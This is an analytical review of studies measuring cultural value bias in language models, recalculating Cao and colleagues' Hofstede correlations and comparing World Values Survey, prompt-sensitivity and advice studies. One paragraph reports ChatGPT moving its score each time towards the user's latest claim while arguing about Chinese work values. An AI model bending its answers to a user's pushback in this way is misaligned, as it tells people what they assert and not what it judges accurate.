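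Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found a weaker effect in 10 models and 11 languages. Naming the country helped more than using its language, and doing both was no better than naming it in English. Whatever the prompt, the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found that naming a country often changed the answers of four recent models substantially, but not always towards those of the country's people.

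Some of the variation between languages may be noise. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reports that, in every language tested, rewording the prompt changed models' answers to World Values Survey questions more than human results varied between samples. The variation also depends on the model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of Swiss referendum questions, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50%. Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

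The most careful test of recent models concerns everyday norms, such as whether it is appropriate to laugh or flirt in a given situation. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on average. They correlated the estimates with the actual ratings across societies, separately for each scenario, which avoids the problem in Ramezani and Xu's figures. The average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33, and the estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones.

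Prompting in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a subset of 16 societies. It also made the societies look more different from each other. But when the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the added differences were closer to the real ones in only two of the four models. The limits of prompting in the local language were clearest for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in either English or Arabic.

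## ChatGPT's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey

Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT Hofstede's 24 value questions directly. They did not need word probabilities because ChatGPT could answer in words. They presented the results at a workshop in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Their abstract reports that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American culture when the questions concerned Americans, and aligned less well with other cultures.

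### How the questions were put

Every question named a nationality. One began "For an average American, having sufficient time for your personal or home life is", followed by the five options. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions about an average Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish person. A second English version opened with a phrase about the country's "culture setting" instead, and a third version was in the country's own language. The researchers repeated a question until ChatGPT gave a definite answer, and added a reminder to choose from the options.

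Some replies still named two options, which the researchers averaged. Asked how much Americans value being consulted by their boss, ChatGPT wrote that they would probably call it at least "very important" or "of moderate importance", which the researchers scored as 2.5. The American score for power distance comes entirely from that half point. The scoring was not entirely consistent. When ChatGPT wrote that doing a service to a friend could be "of utmost or very high importance" for some Americans, the researchers scored this as 1. Averaging the two options to 1.5 would have raised long-term orientation by 20 points.

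To check consistency, the researchers counted how often two versions of a question received the same score. The preprint gives 79% for the United States between the two English wordings, and 42% for Japan between English and Japanese. The answers in its appendix yield these percentages only if scores half a point apart count as the same. The scores match exactly on 13 of 24 questions for the United States (54%) and 6 of 24 for Japan (25%). For example, ChatGPT answered in English that time for personal life was of utmost importance to the average Japanese person, but in Japanese that it was of moderate importance.

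### From 24 answers to a correlation

The appendix prints all the answers, so anyone can redo the calculation. Here are the American answers to the first English wording, put into Hofstede's formulas, beside the published scores that Asseri and Asseri list:

| Dimension | Calculation | ChatGPT | Rank | Published | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(2.5 − 2) + 25(2 − 2) | 17.5 | 4 | 40 | 5 |
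| Individualism | 35(2 − 2) + 35(2 − 1) | 35 | 2.5 | 91 | 1 |
| Masculinity | 35(2 − 2) + 35(3 − 2) | 35 | 2.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(2 − 3) + 25(2 − 2) | −40 | 5 | 46 | 4 |
| Long-term orientation | 40(1 − 2.5) + 25(1 − 1) | −60 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Indulgence | 35(3 − 2) + 40(3 − 2) | 75 | 1 | 68 | 2 |

The two rankings correlate at 0.84. The preprint gives 0.70 because its table of scores mistakenly swaps masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, listing American masculinity as −40 and American uncertainty avoidance as 35. The appendix makes the same mistake in its headings, placing the questions about recognition and promotion under "Uncertainty Avoidance" and those about nervousness and rules under "Masculinity".

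The slip affects the other countries too. Cao and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the scores in Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015). With the two rows swapped, the preprint's scores reproduce all 14 of its correlations with Hofstede's scores. The second figure in each cell below is a recalculation with the rows corrected and does not appear in the preprint.

| Country | English, first wording | English, second wording | Local language |
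|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.41 / 0.49 | – |
| China | −0.77 / −0.71 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.54 / 0.71 |
| Germany | −0.66 / −0.43 | −0.14 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.35 |
| Japan | −0.06 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.14 / −0.09 |
| Spain | 0.26 / −0.89 | −0.06 / −0.06 | 0.32 / −0.70 |

The main result survives the correction, as the United States still fits best in both English versions. For Spain, however, a weak match becomes a nearly reversed order. The correction also weakens a secondary finding, that by the preprint's figures all four other countries fit better in their own language than in the first English wording. After the correction, Japan fits slightly worse in Japanese, and Spain improves only from very bad to bad in Spanish. China improves a great deal in Chinese, and its 0.71 there is higher than the American 0.49 in the second English wording.

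### Six points and six constants

Each of these correlations is calculated from six data points. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.12 for the American correlation of 0.70, so unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eight. With six points, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The corrected American correlation is just below that, and only Spain's reaches it, but Spain's is negative.

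I think the unpublished constants are a worse problem than the small number of points. Cao and colleagues set all six to zero, but Hofstede's method gives no reason to prefer zero. Luther and Brown (2025) used the same questionnaire in *The American Ghost in the Machine* and chose constants meant to centre each dimension's range on 50. If we add their constants to ChatGPT's answers from the first English wording, the correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.66 for the United States and rises from 0.14 to 0.83 for Japan, which becomes the best match of the five.

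Comparing the countries on one dimension at a time avoids this problem, but ChatGPT's answers match Hofstede's data poorly on that test. They give the average Chinese person a higher individualism score than the average American (52.5 against 35), while in Hofstede's data China has the lowest individualism of the five countries and the United States the highest. The rank correlation between ChatGPT's scores and Hofstede's is 0.70 for long-term orientation and between −0.40 and 0.05 for the other five dimensions.

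Some of the American advantage remains, however. ChatGPT's ranking puts the United States an average of 1.0 places from its correct position, compared with 1.25 for Japan, 1.75 for Germany, 2.0 for Spain and 2.3 for China. So ChatGPT may well have described Americans best, but one or two different answers could erase the difference between the United States and Japan.

### Describing Americans and answering like one

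Even a large margin would not show that ChatGPT held American values by default, because Cao and colleagues never asked for its default answers. They changed "you" to "an average American" to avoid giving ChatGPT an identity. Many of the replies describe Americans from the outside, beginning with a reference to "various surveys conducted in the United States".

The abstract also claims that English prompts flatten the differences between cultures and bias the answers towards American culture, which is closer to describing a default. If so, the answers about the other four countries should be closer to the American ones in English than in the local languages. They are only slightly closer, with an average difference of 0.54 points on the five-point scale in English and 0.59 in the local languages. For Spain, the answers are closer to the American ones in Spanish (0.42) than in English (0.69).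 Some of the extra variety in the local languages also looks like error. For example, in German, ChatGPT's score for how often the average German is happy is 5, which stands for "never".

Cao and colleagues also argued with ChatGPT about how much the average Chinese person values interesting work. Its first answer scored 1.5, between "utmost" and "very important". The score went to 2.5 when they said this was wrong and that other things mattered more, to 3.5 when they mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work hardly mattered, and to 1 when they said that everyone in China considered it of utmost importance. They treat the friend's opinion as irrelevant information and conclude that ChatGPT kept its own view. This is hard to reconcile with the full-point change after they mentioned the friend, and each time the score moved in the direction of the user's latest claim.

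### The same questionnaire with other models

Masoud and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 by comparing the United States, China and the Arab countries on each dimension. When asked in English to answer as a person from each place, GPT-4 ranked the United States wrongly on all six dimensions and China wrongly on two. On the other four, it must have swapped the United States and the Arab countries or scored them equally.

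This is the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found, but it isn't strong evidence against their result. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways without ties, and one changed answer can move a country from first to last. The preprint's formula for masculinity also has 25 where Hofstede's manual has 35. Neither study found that models reproduced the published differences between countries at all well. The average correlation over the six dimensions was 0.11 for GPT-4 and −0.39 for GPT-3.5 (by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation).

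Luther and Brown asked for something like a default answer by describing the respondent only as "an average person". They ran the questionnaire 50 times on each of eight models, then added up the distances between each model's scores and the published scores of six countries. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were nearest the United States, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest Iran. When told to answer as an average person from France, all eight models were closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

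These distances also depend on the constants. If all six were zero, GPT-5's default answers would be about 260 points from Iran and 275 from the United States, making Iran the nearest country. The result for France depends on the constants too.

### Ten questions on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) avoided Hofstede's constants by using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map instead. They cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and which qualities children should learn. The researchers put the questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on the map using the same calculation as for countries. They could then calculate a model's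 distance from any of 107 countries and territories.

The basic prompt was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". Tao and colleagues averaged each model's answers across ten wordings of this prompt, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one. All five models' answers were closest to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and all leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Finnish values are not those of the average human being, so the answers don't describe humanity accurately, but they do indicate which values the models express by default.

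They are less informative about the United States. The paper names the three nearest countries for each of the four later models, and the United States is never among them. GPT-3.5 was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 Turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. On this map the models lean towards rich, mostly Protestant democracies, and the Nordic countries and their neighbours match them better than the United States does.

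Tao and colleagues then named a country in the prompt, using the phrases "born in" and "living in". This cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the named country from 2.42 to 1.57, and it brought the answers closer for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48, so naming a country can worsen answers that were already close. For GPT-3, the average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

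### Changes of wording, order and format

A survey answer is weak evidence about a model if it changes with the layout of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether layout affected the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, and asked for either the number of an option or its text. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries.

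Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out a neutral option can change a model's answers. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it showed preferences, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Hofstede's questions have a middle option, but Cao and colleagues pressed ChatGPT for a choice whenever it did not make one.

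Scores from fixed-choice questions may understate how well models match people's values. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, found that models matched human cultures more closely on both the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions when they could answer freely. They too found that reordering the options made the answers inconsistent.

The most direct check on Tao and colleagues' result is Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026). They repeated the ten questions with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, using 30 wordings that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half, though that is a much larger area than the part of the map near the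 United States. GPT-4o was close to where Tao and colleagues had found the GPT models.

The exact positions were far less stable. A friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, more than the distance between GPT-4o and the average country after a country prompt in Tao and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings and divided the sum by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which they take to mean that the noise was larger than the cultural signal.

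That is right for comparisons between models, but the test is less informative about a leaning that all the models share. The more the models agree, the smaller the denominator and the worse the ratio looks, so ten models could all give firmly Western answers and still fail.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found more stability in *GYROval* when they compared models with one another. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, and varied the topic and the model's role. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second randomness setting. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models mostly kept their order. A claim that one model is more secular than another may therefore be reliable even when a claim that it is as secular as Sweden is not. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text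 responses to situations had a median correlation of only 0.04.

### The lean in newer models

Because models' questionnaire answers have so little connection to their other behaviour, the advice they give is more useful evidence about newer models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model for advice on ten personal dilemmas, in seven languages and for people in ten countries. It scored 840 replies for individualism and compared them with the World Values Survey. All three models gave more individualistic advice than the survey would predict. The gap averaged 0.76 points and was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. By topic, it was largest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, while advice about authority at work was less individualistic than the survey would predict.

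Japan was the only country for which the models' advice was less individualistic than the survey answers. The study attributes this to old stereotypes of Japanese culture. Naming the country had a large effect on all three models' advice, but using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualistic, and hardly changed GPT-5.4's.
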